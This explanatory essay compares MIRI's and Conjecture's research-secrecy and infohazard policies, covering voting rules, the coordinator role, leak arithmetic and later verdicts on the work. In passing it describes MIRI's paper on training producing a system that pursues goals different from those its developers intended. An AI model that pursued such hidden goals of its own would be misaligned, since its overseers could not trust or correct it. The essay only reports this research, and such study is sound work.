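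Another questioner asked whether secrecy would hurt the research by cutting off criticism. Shlegeris worried very little about losing comments from people who would not have engaged deeply anyway. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had written that in nearly a decade of publishing its reasoning, GiveWell had rarely received an important new consideration from an unexpected commenter. Most of the valuable criticism had come from a few highly informed people. Shlegeris did worry that such people would find it harder to contribute to MIRI's work. Karnofsky's experience suggests that MIRI loses little by withholding notes from the general public, but it also supports showing them to a few well-chosen outsiders.

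### What MIRI published from 2018 to 2020

The public could still read a good deal of MIRI's research. In autumn 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant released *Embedded Agency*, which recast the agent-foundations agenda as several angles on the unsolved problem of describing good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent has no sharp boundary with its surroundings and is smaller than they are. It must reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other.

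The last of these problems led to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the second of the two papers MIRI had promised donors. The paper examines cases where training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one the developers trained for, just as humans have goals other than the reproductive success evolution selected for. Hubinger began work on the paper as a MIRI intern, with Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI: Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse. Shlegeris called its ideas extremely important and wished more people interested in AI safety understood them.

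MIRI (2020) named two pieces of work as its most interesting public research of that year. The first, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, is a new way to model agency. Older models start with an agent and an environment that persist over time and exchange inputs and outputs through a fixed channel. Garrabrant treated the boundary between agent and environment as depending on how one chooses to divide up a situation. The second, Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering. Kosoy hoped it would let researchers apply learning theory, the mathematics of learning from data, to problems that had seemed incompatible with it. Hubinger contributed a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI.

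Much of this came from people the default barely affected. Hubinger had his exception, and Kosoy used her own judgement. Stuart Armstrong, whose papers MIRI also listed, was a research associate employed by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The 2018 list includes posts by summer interns and a contractor. Garrabrant and Demski were regular MIRI researchers and published a lot, but on agent foundations, where MIRI had always been fairly open. An outsider judging the policy by the volume of MIRI's public work would therefore have underestimated how much MIRI held back.

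In its review of 2018, MIRI (2019) described its public results as interesting but not groundbreaking, and asked readers not to treat them as a measure of overall progress. Later that year, MIRI introduced its list of public results for 2019 with a similar disclaimer, and in 2020 it called its public work unrepresentative "as a rule".

The default also ended one of the few checks that outsiders had. Garrabrant had been forecasting how much progress the published work in each area of agent foundations would show, then scoring the results. More of the 2018 research stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. The forecasts probably predated MIRI's decision to extend nondisclosure to most of its research, which may be why they were wrong. MIRI made no new forecasts for 2019 because it found its own disclosures too difficult to predict.

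## What did Conjecture treat as dangerous to share, and why?

Conjecture expected trouble sooner than MIRI, which feared harm years away. When Conjecture launched in April 2022, a reader asked why its founders, who came from EleutherAI, now planned to keep their work private by default. Leahy replied that people who seriously try to align existing kinds of AI systems are almost guaranteed to stumble on ideas that make those systems more capable. He added that poor alignment was arguably one of the main things limiting the usefulness of current models, so even small improvements could remove the limit. For example, a language model that reliably does what its user asks is easier to control and also easier to sell.

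Leahy said that EleutherAI had already run into this difficulty. He said it had never favoured releasing everything and had not publicised every discovery, but that a public open-source community can keep only so much private. In adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a LessWrong Q&A the same month, Leahy defended EleutherAI's release of large language models. He thought the danger came from people knowing that such models were possible and that they improve predictably as developers make them larger. He expected releasing the models themselves to help alignment researchers more than it would shorten timelines.

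At Conjecture he wanted to decide whether to share each finding before it got out, instead of doing "retroactive damage control". Because information can't be taken back, he wanted people to spread it only on purpose, though he did not want to make publishing as hard as possible.

This caution extended to alignment questions even before Conjecture had a written policy. In the same session, Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools developed for current models would also work on more general decision-making systems. Leahy said yes, but would not explain why until the company had reviewed whether the explanation was infohazardous. He said he was unsure how dangerous it was. Another participant later asked how the review had turned out and got no reply in the thread.

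### Why publish a secrecy policy?

One of Conjecture's three reasons for publishing its policy that July was accountability. It thought that organizations experimenting on large models had to be extremely careful not to speed up AGI, and that announcing its rules would make it shameful to break them. The published rules give outsiders only a limited check. Outsiders might notice if Conjecture published a faster way to train networks, but not if it kept a harmless result secret or if a secret quietly reached a competitor.

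Conjecture also hoped that similar policies would help alignment organizations work together. Two researchers can talk more freely if each knows what the other may pass on and to whom. MIRI's Shlegeris had no such understanding when he talked to a researcher outside MIRI in 2019. The main penalty for breaking such an agreement was a ruined reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough in a field as small as alignment.

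Its remaining reason was to start a discussion that would lead to better policies. Christiano, Hubinger, Kosoy and Yudkowsky were among those who commented on the draft. The reviewers disagreed about some of the content and presentation, and Conjecture asked readers for more suggestions.

### What counted as an infohazard

Conjecture acknowledged that people used "infohazard" in two senses: information that harms whoever hears it, and information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had published the post "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info". Conjecture still used the word for information that would bring AGI closer.

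To hide other types of information, such as anything that might hurt its reputation, Conjecture would have to extend the policy's scope explicitly. Even with this limit, an outsider could not easily tell whether Conjecture was keeping a secret for safety or for commercial reasons, because it planned to sell products and any AI company would want to keep a faster training method from its competitors.

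Conjecture listed five things that staff should presume to be infohazards:

1. code that trains neural networks faster
2. a new technique for training networks faster
3. a new, specific theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a faster training technique that is already in the literature
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using or building such a technique

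Conjecture considered it obvious that leaking code, techniques or theories was dangerous. Another laboratory could run leaked code almost immediately, but it would have to implement a technique, and to use a theory it would first have to work out a technique based on it. A theory is probably the hardest of the three to keep secret, because a researcher can reveal it in conversation.

Conjecture wanted staff to hide its use of even published techniques, because it believed that talking about them draws more attention to harmful ideas. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Someone looking for a way to do harm faces a vast number of possibilities, and pointing to the most powerful ones makes the search much shorter, even if all of them are public.

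The same applies to better ways of training models. The literature contains many proposed speed-ups, and finding out which ones work on a large network takes time and computing power. If a company that trains large models adopts one, its competitors learn that somebody competent thought it worth the effort. They learn almost as much if the company's engineers start asking detailed questions about the paper that proposed it. Leahy had reasoned similarly about large language models when he said that the danger came from knowing they were possible.

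How much a competitor would learn from noticing someone's interest depends on whose interest it is. Conjecture was a small startup, but its founders had helped build well-known open models, so engineers elsewhere might have paid some attention to its choices. The rule could also make Conjecture's experiments harder for other researchers to repeat. The company trained its own models, partly to control the conditions of its experiments, and the rule, taken literally, would prevent it from fully describing how it had trained a model if it had used a published speed-up.

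Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Conjecture seems to have had this in mind when it advised staff to talk about other work and avoid implying that an infohazard existed. If someone asked directly, though, staff were to admit that they were following a policy of hiding information and explain why.

All five examples concern training speed, which is odd because Leahy had argued at the launch that better alignment could make models more useful. A method that makes a finished model follow instructions more reliably does not speed up training, so staff would have had to catch it under the broader rule that any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret.

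### How many people can keep a secret?

Conjecture used a short calculation to argue for restricting information even inside the company. Suppose that each person who knows a secret keeps it with probability *p*, and that one person's lapse has no connection with another's. The chance that *n* people all keep it is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Conjecture worked this out for 30 people. The same formula gives much better odds for a group of five:

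| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 5 keep it | Chance that all 30 keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with everyone in the company "will leak out". That claim is too strong if each person is 99% reliable, since the secret would survive about three times in four. At 95% reliability, a leak becomes more likely than not once 14 people know, and at 90% it takes only seven. Conjecture did not claim to have measured how reliable its staff were, so these figures show why the number of people matters but not how large a group is safe.

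The formula assumes that lapses are independent, but they may have a common cause, such as a habit of discussing projects in the wrong chat channel. If people tend to lapse together, and each is as reliable as before, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than the table shows. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks the secret or nobody does, 30 people who are each 95% reliable are as safe as one such person. People may also take more care with a secret that only five of them know than with one shared more widely, which would make the table too optimistic about large groups.

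The formula also assumes that everyone is equally reliable. If 28 people never leak and two each keep a secret only a quarter of the time, their average reliability is 95%, but the secret survives only about 6% of the time. In that group, choosing the right people would matter more than limiting their number. But Conjecture wrote that it could not be perfectly selective about whom it hired or assigned to secret projects, and that most people are poor at predicting whether they could keep a secret.

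Splitting staff into small groups means that a leak exposes one project instead of everything, unless it comes from the infohazard coordinator, who knew about every project. It does not by itself make leaks rarer. If 30 people who are each 95% reliable form six groups of five, and each group has one secret, any particular secret stays secret with probability 0.77, but the chance that all six do is still 0.21.

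Conjecture added that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, so keeping secrets was "luckily" less of a problem for people who expected AGI soon. Its case for secrecy did not depend on AGI being far off, because a faster way to train existing networks could do damage immediately, unlike the new theory MIRI was looking for.

Conjecture wanted to keep infohazards from everyone, including people who could not use them, since each additional person who knows gives the information another chance to spread. It accepted that some leaks would do little harm and others a great deal, but thought people usually could not tell which in advance.

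### Whole projects, and honest mistakes

One secret is also easier to keep track of than a hundred, so Conjecture sealed off whole projects and code repositories instead of classifying each technical insight separately. An employee then only had to remember that a project was secret, and did not have to judge every detail of it in the middle of a conversation. Conjecture called this method crude and accepted that it would make more things secret than necessary. Ideas were the hardest to keep track of, so Conjecture tried to contain them within projects too where possible.

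Conjecture gave reasons to think this secrecy had drawbacks. It wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food", not solutions, and that their whole value comes from sharing them. It also said that asking many people about one's work helps a lot. But a researcher on a sealed project could not ask most colleagues even harmless questions about it unless the project's members had agreed in writing that those questions could be shared outside it.

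The policy was mainly meant to prevent accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to later policies. It expected staff to make mistakes because few people have practice in keeping much of their work private. Much of its advice concerned ordinary slips. Google Docs keeps deleted text in a document's history, so Conjecture advised staff to share view-only copies when they had to share a document. It also advised them to avoid bragging to romantic interests and to talk instead of writing when they could, because computers often record written messages without anyone noticing.

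These precautions would not do much against a determined thief. Every secret project had an access document listing who knew about it, which would be useful to a thief. Conjecture called these documents a minor security hazard but kept them because its staff needed them to coordinate. It also had information security procedures but left them out of the published policy for security reasons, so outsiders could not judge how well it would resist an attack. This matters because the more valuable a training method is, the more likely someone is to try to steal it.

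### How could staff recognize a dangerous idea?

In November 2022 a reader, Roman Leventov, commented that Conjecture had written a process document more than a policy. Leventov wanted help deciding whether to treat a particular idea as infohazardous, and why, but found little beyond the five examples. Conjecture seemed to leave that decision to the judgement of project leaders and the coordinator. Leventov also wondered whether Conjecture had written criteria that were themselves private or secret.

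The objection is largely right, although Conjecture gave some further advice in example scenarios that accompanied the policy. In one of them, an employee on a public project thinks of experiments that may also improve capabilities. Conjecture suggested that if nobody knows whether the experiments are dangerous, it is safer to assume they are, and a separate secret project could find out. If the employee thinks a capabilities gain is very unlikely, and the idea would help alignment, they may discuss it without treating it as secret. But Conjecture told anyone with any doubt to follow the more cautious advice.

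That still leaves a lot to judgement. Conjecture did not say how likely or how large a gain in capabilities had to be before it mattered. It also did not discuss whether secrecy is worthwhile when other laboratories will probably find the same thing soon.

When Conjecture published the policy, it promised to write better guidelines for assigning projects to a level after trying the policy for some months. Its retrospective, which came out about a week after Leventov's comment, repeated the reasons for publishing the policy but did not mention guidelines. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version on its website also dated July 2022, does not include the promise, the scenarios or any guidelines. Conjecture may have written guidelines for its own staff.

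Conjecture could reasonably have answered that no written test would work, because it thought people usually can't tell beforehand which leaks will be serious. A detailed list of the ideas it feared most would also have drawn attention to them. But Conjecture could have told staff what to weigh without naming any techniques. Kosoy had suggested some such considerations in 2020. She thought no single group was likely to reach safe AGI by itself until late in the process, so researchers should expect to publish most results before then. She also thought researchers should usually not start work they would have to keep secret, whereas Conjecture was certain that some of its employees would do such work.

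## Who could be told a Conjecture secret, and by what steps?

Conjecture gave its staff few criteria for recognizing a dangerous idea, but it set out in detail who could hear about one and whose permission that required. The rules covered employees, interns and collaborators. They did not apply to discussions before July 2022, which had been informal.

### What each level allowed

The members of each secret project at Conjecture kept an exact list of everyone who knew about it. The list always included Leahy, the infohazard coordinator, and could include outsiders. It was in the project's access document, in a folder or code repository that only people on the list could open. Everything related to the project was also secret unless everyone on the list agreed in writing to "whitelist" a particular fact, which made that fact private rather than public. Leahy could not whitelist a fact alone.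 A team might whitelist the fact that it was studying how language models store information but keep its findings secret.

A private project was open to one or more groups. Conjecture's example was a project that "Conjecture and Redwood know about", referring to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. The access document had to name the groups that knew, but not every person in them, because Conjecture did not have time to track every conversation. Staff could not put private information in a paper or on a forum, and could discuss it on messaging platforms only in small, protected channels where it was clear who was reading.

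An employee did not need permission to tell someone a private fact, but had to check whether anyone else in that person's group already knew, discuss how to handle infohazards and which groups had access, and tell colleagues at Conjecture afterwards. Private information could therefore spread widely. Conjecture had at least 22 employees by June 2023, so a project open to the whole company and one other laboratory could easily reach the 30 people in Conjecture's leak calculation. Conjecture called the vagueness of these groups a necessary evil and told staff to use the private level sparingly, since it was clearer to make something either secret or public.

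Public information was anything an employee could tell their mother, although Conjecture still expected some discretion. Posts on LessWrong and messages in the open channels of EleutherAI's chat server counted as public.

Conjecture's internal rule was to share secrets on a "need to know" basis. Ideally, people without that need would not learn how many secret projects existed, who worked on them or what they were about. Employees could tell colleagues that they worked on secret projects, but nothing more.

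By default, staff were to share secret and private information orally, although Conjecture acknowledged that writing reaches more people and is easier to take in. A new member of a long-running project would presumably have to learn much of this information by asking.

### One project from start to publication

To see how the rules fit together, suppose that Ana, a researcher at Conjecture, is studying how a language model stores facts. She notices that much of the training data barely changes the model and suspects that skipping it would make training faster.

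Ana asks Leahy to start a secret project. Any employee can ask for this, and Leahy's default answer is yes. To refuse, he has to show that the matter is too complicated to accept at once, and he may change his mind later. Even if Ana does not ask, the project should start out secret, because it could conceivably advance capabilities.

Leahy and Ana, the project leader, then discuss what information the project covers, in what form it already exists, who knows about it and who should know, and which level it belongs to. They write an access document and move Ana's existing notes into a restricted folder. Ana told a colleague, Tom, about the idea over lunch last week, so they add his name to the list.

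Tom suggests bringing in an engineer from another laboratory. He discusses this with Ana, then they tell every project member and give each a chance to object. If someone objects, Leahy decides. If nobody does, Leahy can still veto the engineer, but he is supposed to do so only if he has private information about why adding this person would be a bad idea. The engineer can join as a named individual. If the engineer's laboratory joins as a partner, its infohazard coordinator also gets access.

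A month later, at an informal gathering of alignment researchers, a stranger describes an idea very close to Ana's. Ana wants to compare notes, and they may never meet again. She can ask questions and learn how far the stranger has got, but she can't discuss her own project until the stranger has gone through the same steps as the engineer. Conjecture described this case in an example scenario and called the delay "a feature and not a bug".

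The experiments suggest that the trick works only on very small models. Ana thinks Redwood's researchers would find the work useful and proposes moving it from secret to private so that people there can hear about it. All the members and Leahy have to agree. Tom is still nervous and says no, which stops the move. Leahy could have overruled him about adding the engineer, but Conjecture's rules do not let anyone overrule a member who opposes lowering the level of secrecy.

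Tom eventually agrees, and some months later Ana wants to publish. Every member has to agree again, and they also have to consult trusted people outside Conjecture and get a strong majority of them to agree. Conjecture did not describe a direct route from secret to public, so a secret project would apparently need both rounds of approval, although the second could perhaps come soon after the first. It also did not define a "member" of a private project. If the word covered everyone in the groups that knew about the project, Ana would need everyone at Redwood to agree, so Conjecture probably meant only the people working on it.

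### Why release was harder than secrecy

Suppose instead that Ana's project had started as public and she had noticed the danger halfway through. To make it secret, she would have to persuade Leahy and, in most cases, the project leader. The other members would have no vote. If the project had been private, the team would also try to contact everyone who knew about it and ask them to read the policy and add their names to the access document. People who would no longer work on the project would go on a separate list.

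Conjecture wanted staff to make information more secret only if it was particularly sensitive, and to do so carefully, because of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something makes more people look for it. It advised against ever moving a project from public to private, reasoning that anything dangerous enough to withdraw was presumably dangerous enough to be secret.

One person could thus start a project as a secret more or less on request, while releasing it took everyone in the project and several people outside the company. This imbalance makes sense because a company can still publish something it wrongly kept secret, but cannot withdraw something it wrongly published. It is harder to justify when delay is also dangerous. Conjecture expected AGI within a few years, so keeping a useful result secret for a year might have used up much of the time in which it could have helped.

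Requiring unanimity also meant, as a commenter pointed out, that the more people at Conjecture knew a secret, the harder it would be to make it private within Conjecture. Conjecture may not have intended this. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a team of three agrees 73% of the time, a team of ten 35% and a team of 20 only 12%. Real colleagues would talk and persuade each other, so the true odds are probably better. The pattern is still odd, because a secret that 20 people know is already more likely to leak than one that three people know, so there is less to gain by keeping it. The commenter wanted the number of votes needed to rise more slowly than the size of the group, which would also stop very small groups from having so much control.

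Another commenter worked at Lightcone, whose Bay Area offices some Conjecture staff used in 2022. This commenter argued that an organization that has to move fast should not decide things by consensus, and would have preferred to put one person in charge of each decision. Failing that, a certain number of people could have the power to veto it, so that the person in charge would need reasonable support but not everyone's.

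### Did the outside reviewers ever meet?

When Conjecture launched in April 2022, Leahy said it planned to ask outside alignment researchers whether to publish each piece of work, and would consult them before releasing any of its models. The July policy limited this outside review to projects moving from private to public. If Leahy and a project leader agreed at the start that a project was harmless, its members could publish without asking anyone outside.

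In July Conjecture was still looking for reviewers. It suggested Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had also commented on the draft. It said it was contacting people and would add their names once they confirmed, and it asked readers to suggest others. Another version of the policy on its website, which seems to be later, keeps the requirement for a strong majority of outsiders but leaves out the four names. Its part on enforcement still refers to a list of trusted sources, but the policy doesn't include one.

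It is unclear whether the panel ever met. Conjecture's November 2022 retrospective discussed the infohazard policy but did not mention outside reviewers or any project that had moved from private to public. In June 2023 two anonymous critics, in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, urged Conjecture to show a small pool of trusted researchers any technical plans it thought too hazardous to publish. Conjecture's reply to their draft did not mention an existing panel. Reviewers may have worked quietly, or they may have had nothing to review because no private project was ever ready for release.

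The reviewers would have to learn about a private project to judge it, but staff could share private information only with groups named in the access document, so a team would presumably have to add the reviewers to it first. Conjecture did not say how many reviewers there would be or what counted as a "strong" majority. With four reviewers, a strong majority would probably be three, so two doubtful reviewers could block a paper that everyone at Conjecture wanted to publish. For joint projects, Conjecture wanted both organizations to choose one or more people they trusted to decide whether to publish.

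The Lightcone commenter expected outside review to be very slow, and warned that something people expect to take days can take months. Lightcone staff assumed that every external party would be too slow and tried not to depend on any. The commenter still did not think the idea was bad, and suggested that the reviewers agree in advance to act as voters and to answer within, say, a month.

### The coordinator

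Conjecture gave the coordinator access to every project because it wanted one person whom staff could ask about infohazards, and who could help set standards and settle unclear cases. It also thought that whoever was running the company needed to know what it was working on and what it was deliberately leaving alone. If Leahy could no longer be coordinator, the role would pass to Alfour, then to Black and then to "Adam", presumably Adam Shimi, who ran Refine. In the other version of the policy, Conjecture replaced these names with job titles, starting with the chief executive and ending with the research leads.

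One person with this much control can hold up everyone else, as the Lightcone commenter explained. The coordinator has great power over a project but may not be in regular contact with it, so a team that wants to consult a colleague has to wait until the coordinator has time. If the wait is long enough, the team stops asking and brings the colleague in much later than it should have. The project might then finish two months later than it could have, because reaching the coordinator was too much trouble.

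The commenter proposed deadlines for the coordinator:

- A question about whether to share a private project with a particular person would get an answer the same day, if possible within three hours.
- A request to add someone to a secret project would get an answer within two days.
- A request to change a project's level would get an opinion within five working days. The coordinator would then either refuse or start the change within two weeks of the request.

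The commenter was partly guessing, and did not know how many projects the coordinator would handle or whether the coordinator would belong to the project teams. Under Conjecture's rules, staff could share private information within the right groups without involving Leahy, and his default was to accept new secrets. But a team could not add someone to a secret project without giving him the chance to veto it, or make a secret project private without his agreement, and he was also running the company. Conjecture reported in its retrospective that raising money had taken much more time than expected and had used up senior staff's time. Delays are therefore plausible, though nobody has published an example of one. The other version of Conjecture's policy did not add deadlines for changing a project's level.

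The same commenter worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss the whole strategy with, since nobody else at Conjecture would have all the information he held. The commenter had found it very hard to make strategic decisions alone and suggested that two people should know every secret. This would have slightly weakened Conjecture's protection against leaks, since a second person could then reveal everything.

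The anonymous critics of 2023 worried more about the policy's effect on staff than on Leahy. They thought it concentrated power in the chief executive even more than is normal at a technology company. Employees who did not know about some projects would find it harder to judge the company's strategy or to notice if it was adding to the risks from AI. The critics pointed out that staff have sometimes held technology companies to account by protesting or leaving. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested. Conjecture employees could not protest against a project they had never heard of. The critics were unsure how serious the problem was, because they did not know how much Conjecture kept secret internally.

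They also noted that, as far as they knew, either Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the company's owners could overturn the policy. They understood that the founders controlled most of the voting shares and that venture capital investors owned about a third of the company. They called the policy one of the most restrictive at any AI company, but hesitated to rely on it if Conjecture came under commercial pressure. This is a fair criticism of any internal rule, although publishing this one made it more embarrassing for Conjecture to abandon. Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, so it did not address the points about the coordinator or who could change the policy.

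### What happened to people who broke the rules?

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who leaked an infohazard on purpose, including a senior executive, would lose their job immediately. Collaborators had to follow the policy too, but Conjecture did not mention asking them to sign anything. Since it could not dismiss them, it would have had to rely mainly on their fear of a ruined reputation.

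Leahy, Conjecture's coordinator, could decide alone whether a leak was intentional, but he had to be open about the decision with everyone who knew the secret. Conjecture acknowledged that this put his reputation at stake. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge the case, and Conjecture said it might bring in outside reviewers from its list of trusted sources. It had not yet filled that list, which its publication safeguard also depended on.

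Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, especially in the first few months. It wanted staff to report slips quickly so that it could improve the rules, and said it would not fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless the leak was particularly egregious. Employees who realized after a conversation that they had said too much were to tell the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who had heard it. Rushing back to ask listeners to keep the secret could make things worse, since they might not have noticed anything important.

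The policy called for the whole company to discuss it every three months. Staff would talk about what had gone well or badly, and project leaders would check that their access documents were up to date. A reader of the published policy asked for an update on how it was working after about six months, but recognized that an honest answer might leak something.

### Admitting to secrets without advertising them

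Conjecture required staff to admit to the policy if someone asked directly, a rule it called "meta-honesty". This seems to conflict with its advice to avoid implying that infohazards existed and to talk about other work. Conjecture accepted that the best reply was sometimes a "hard no", in which the employee said plainly that something was infohazardous and that they would not discuss it.

These two pieces of advice are compatible. In one of the example scenarios, a researcher from another organization asks a Conjecture employee at a conference what people at Conjecture are working on. The employee should describe the public projects, and may add that there are private and secret ones that Conjecture does not discuss. Even an employee who has no secret projects may say this, so the remark does not reveal who has them. Conjecture had already disclosed that it had secrets by publishing its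 policy.

Questions about a particular subject are harder. Suppose someone asks Ana whether Conjecture has looked at skipping training data. If she changes the subject, an attentive listener may notice. If she says she can't discuss it, after talking freely about everything else, she has more or less said yes. Governments handle this by refusing to confirm or deny anything in a whole category, even when they have nothing to hide, but Conjecture did not tell its staff to do that.

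A commenter suggested preparing approved statements that staff could practise in advance. People who already knew a secret would check each statement for what a clever listener could infer from it, which is difficult to do during a conversation. The commenter accepted that this would create a collection of highly sensitive documents, but thought it better than having staff improvise.

If a Conjecture employee heard someone speaking publicly about an idea close to a secret project, they could talk to that person about the risk only if they were confident they wouldn't give anything away. Anyone with doubts was to ask the project leader and the coordinator first. This advice makes sense because the speaker would learn from a warning that the idea was probably good.

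### How the two sets of rules compare

MIRI's default covered more than Conjecture's, but MIRI's researchers may have found it easier to publish. By Soares's account, researchers could publish their work if they all thought it should obviously be public. A Conjecture team that agreed on this still needed outsiders' approval if its project was private. Some people at MIRI, such as Hubinger, had exceptions from the start, whereas Conjecture's policy applied to all employees, including its founders.

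Soares wanted MIRI's researchers to talk freely to each other, but Conjecture kept secrets from many of its own staff because its main worry was how many people knew them.

Conjecture's rules are much easier to criticize than MIRI's because Conjecture published them. In a single comment thread, readers noticed that its voting rule worked badly for large groups and that its coordinator could become a bottleneck. MIRI's rules may have had equally serious problems, but outsiders could not find them because they had never seen the rules.

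| | MIRI | Conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Most of its research, whatever the subject | Information that could speed up AGI |
| Default | Results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them | New projects that could conceivably advance capabilities start out secret |
| Who decides on release | MIRI published no general rule; Soares said that researchers who all agreed could publish | All members and the coordinator for a move to private; all members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders for a move to public |
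| Outside audiences | Possibly other closed safety groups, or groups strongly committed to security and the common good; MIRI named none | Named individuals for secret projects, whole groups for private ones, and the coordinator of any partner organization |
| Written rules | The 2018 announcement and a later forum comment by Soares, with no published procedure | A published procedure, without the information security measures |

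## What did the organizations later say their research had achieved?

Neither organization's rules required it to show outsiders the work it withheld, so most of what the public knows about how that work went comes from the people who ran it. MIRI's leaders gave up on their main secret programme less than two years after reporting good progress on it. Conjecture's founders judged their work harshly after eight months, changed direction, and closed the company in 2026.

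### MIRI's verdicts on the 2017 programme

In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the 2017 research programme "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations". It also said that the work was going significantly slower than it would like, partly because software development is usually slow, and that it was eager to hire more people to speed up the work.

MIRI (2019), a fundraising post published that December, was less positive. Soares wrote that progress had been slower than expected, and that he was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. But he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at a problem for hours, realize they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away with a clearer idea of it. They might notice, for example, that order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "comes before", was the right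 tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had expected exciting results sooner, but still thought they would come "reasonably soon".

Soares judged progress largely by how confused he felt. That suits a programme aimed at deconfusion, but people can feel steadily less confused while working on an approach that will fail. In 2018 he had argued that clarifying ideas spread fast once they make sense, which suggests that a better test is whether strangers can use an idea after hearing it explained. MIRI could not run that test on work it was keeping private.

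A year later Soares wrote in MIRI's 2020 strategy update that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI put this more mildly in its newsletter, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected".

Soares gave three possible causes and did not know which was right: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the subject might be inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. Another team could reasonably try again if MIRI had only carried out the work badly, but if the theory was flawed, a second attempt would waste years that Soares thought the field did not have. Outsiders could not help him decide, because they had seen neither the theory nor the software.

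Secrecy is not among the three causes, but it could have contributed to the first, poor execution, if MIRI's researchers missed a mistake that a knowledgeable outsider would have caught. Soares also said that he and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because MIRI was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment looked. In 2018 he had expected the policy to speed up the research overall. The work might have gone even more slowly if the researchers had been writing papers and answering questions from outsiders, so the slow progress doesn't prove him wrong. He did not say in 2020 whether he thought the policy had sped up the work.

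MIRI partly credited the change of course to its researchers' living arrangements during the pandemic. Those who had moved together to quieter places reported shorter feedback cycles, experiments aimed more directly at the important uncertainties, and, as a result, more changes of direction. The largest was the move away from the 2017 programme. So MIRI's researchers could recognize a failing project without outside critics, though it took them about three years.

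MIRI did not abandon the programme completely after the failure. Many people there, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the projects, some moved to other experiments, and others left. MIRI was no more optimistic about other groups' approaches than before, and expected its next projects not to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI repeated Soares's verdict but did not say which of his three explanations it now favoured. It said it had kept supporting the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while looking for better plans, but did not report what the rescue attempts had found. MIRI thought that nobody, itself included, had made much progress on alignment compared with what was needed. By then Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humans at their current level of intelligence should not attempt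 the technical problem. They wanted humanity to halt AI development and find ways to enhance human thinking first.

### The year MIRI published scores

MIRI's only numerical record from the period of the policy covers its public research in 2018. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas between February and December. He used a scale on which 1 means limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest, 3 modest, 4 modest-to-strong and 5 sizable. The scores depend mainly on the most important results of the year, so one large result counts for more than many small ones. The following year MIRI published his assessment of what had actually come out:

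| Area | What the research is about | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision theory | Working out the consequences of different choices in order to pick the best | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | Modelling a large, complex world with no sharp line between it and the agent | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | Building very capable agents that people can trust with a task | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | Keeping the parts of a system from working at cross purposes | 2 | 2 |
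| Other | Work that fits none of these areas, or several of them | 2 | 2 |

Progress exceeded the prediction in no area and fell short in three. This was worse than from 2015, when MIRI began making such predictions, to 2017, when progress fell short in only three of 15 cases in the categories it used at the time. But a different forecaster, Soares, made the earlier predictions, so the two records partly reflect how optimistic each forecaster was.

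The 2018 scores left out research that MIRI kept private, which is the main reason not to read them as a sign of a bad year. Garrabrant's predictions excluded work that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, and his final scores covered only published work. MIRI kept more private that year than he had expected, which alone could have lowered the scores. An outsider therefore could not tell whether MIRI had done less agent-foundations research than planned, or had done as much as planned but published less of it.

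At least one low score also depended on how Garrabrant dated results. Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, had shown that ordinary probability theory could solve one of the problems that had led MIRI to develop logical induction. Garrabrant thought this result deserved a 2, but counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat found it, rather than 2018, when the write-up appeared. If he had used the publication date, embedded world-models would presumably have scored 2 instead of 1.

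Readers can argue about that choice because they can read Eisenstat's result, and they can compare Garrabrant's scores with what later happened to the work. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper on trained systems that develop goals of their own, accounted for most of the 2 in subsystem alignment. By the end of 2019, MIRI was "extremely happy" about the discussion and research it had prompted elsewhere, and Garrabrant ranked it with *Embedded Agency* in importance as an explanation of the main difficulties. MIRI had thus rated some work that others took up as weak-to-modest, while it abandoned the secret programme whose progress it had called significant. The two ratings use different scales, but they suggest that MIRI's early impressions were an uncertain guide to which of its work would prove useful.

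### Did MIRI release anything from the programme?

MIRI does not appear to have released the theory, algorithms or software of the 2017 programme, even after the programme failed. It came closest in 2018, when Soares promised a paper on the tiling agents problem, which he had solved as a by-product of the programme. MIRI did not include the paper in its December 2019 list of major write-ups, and there is no sign that MIRI ever published it.

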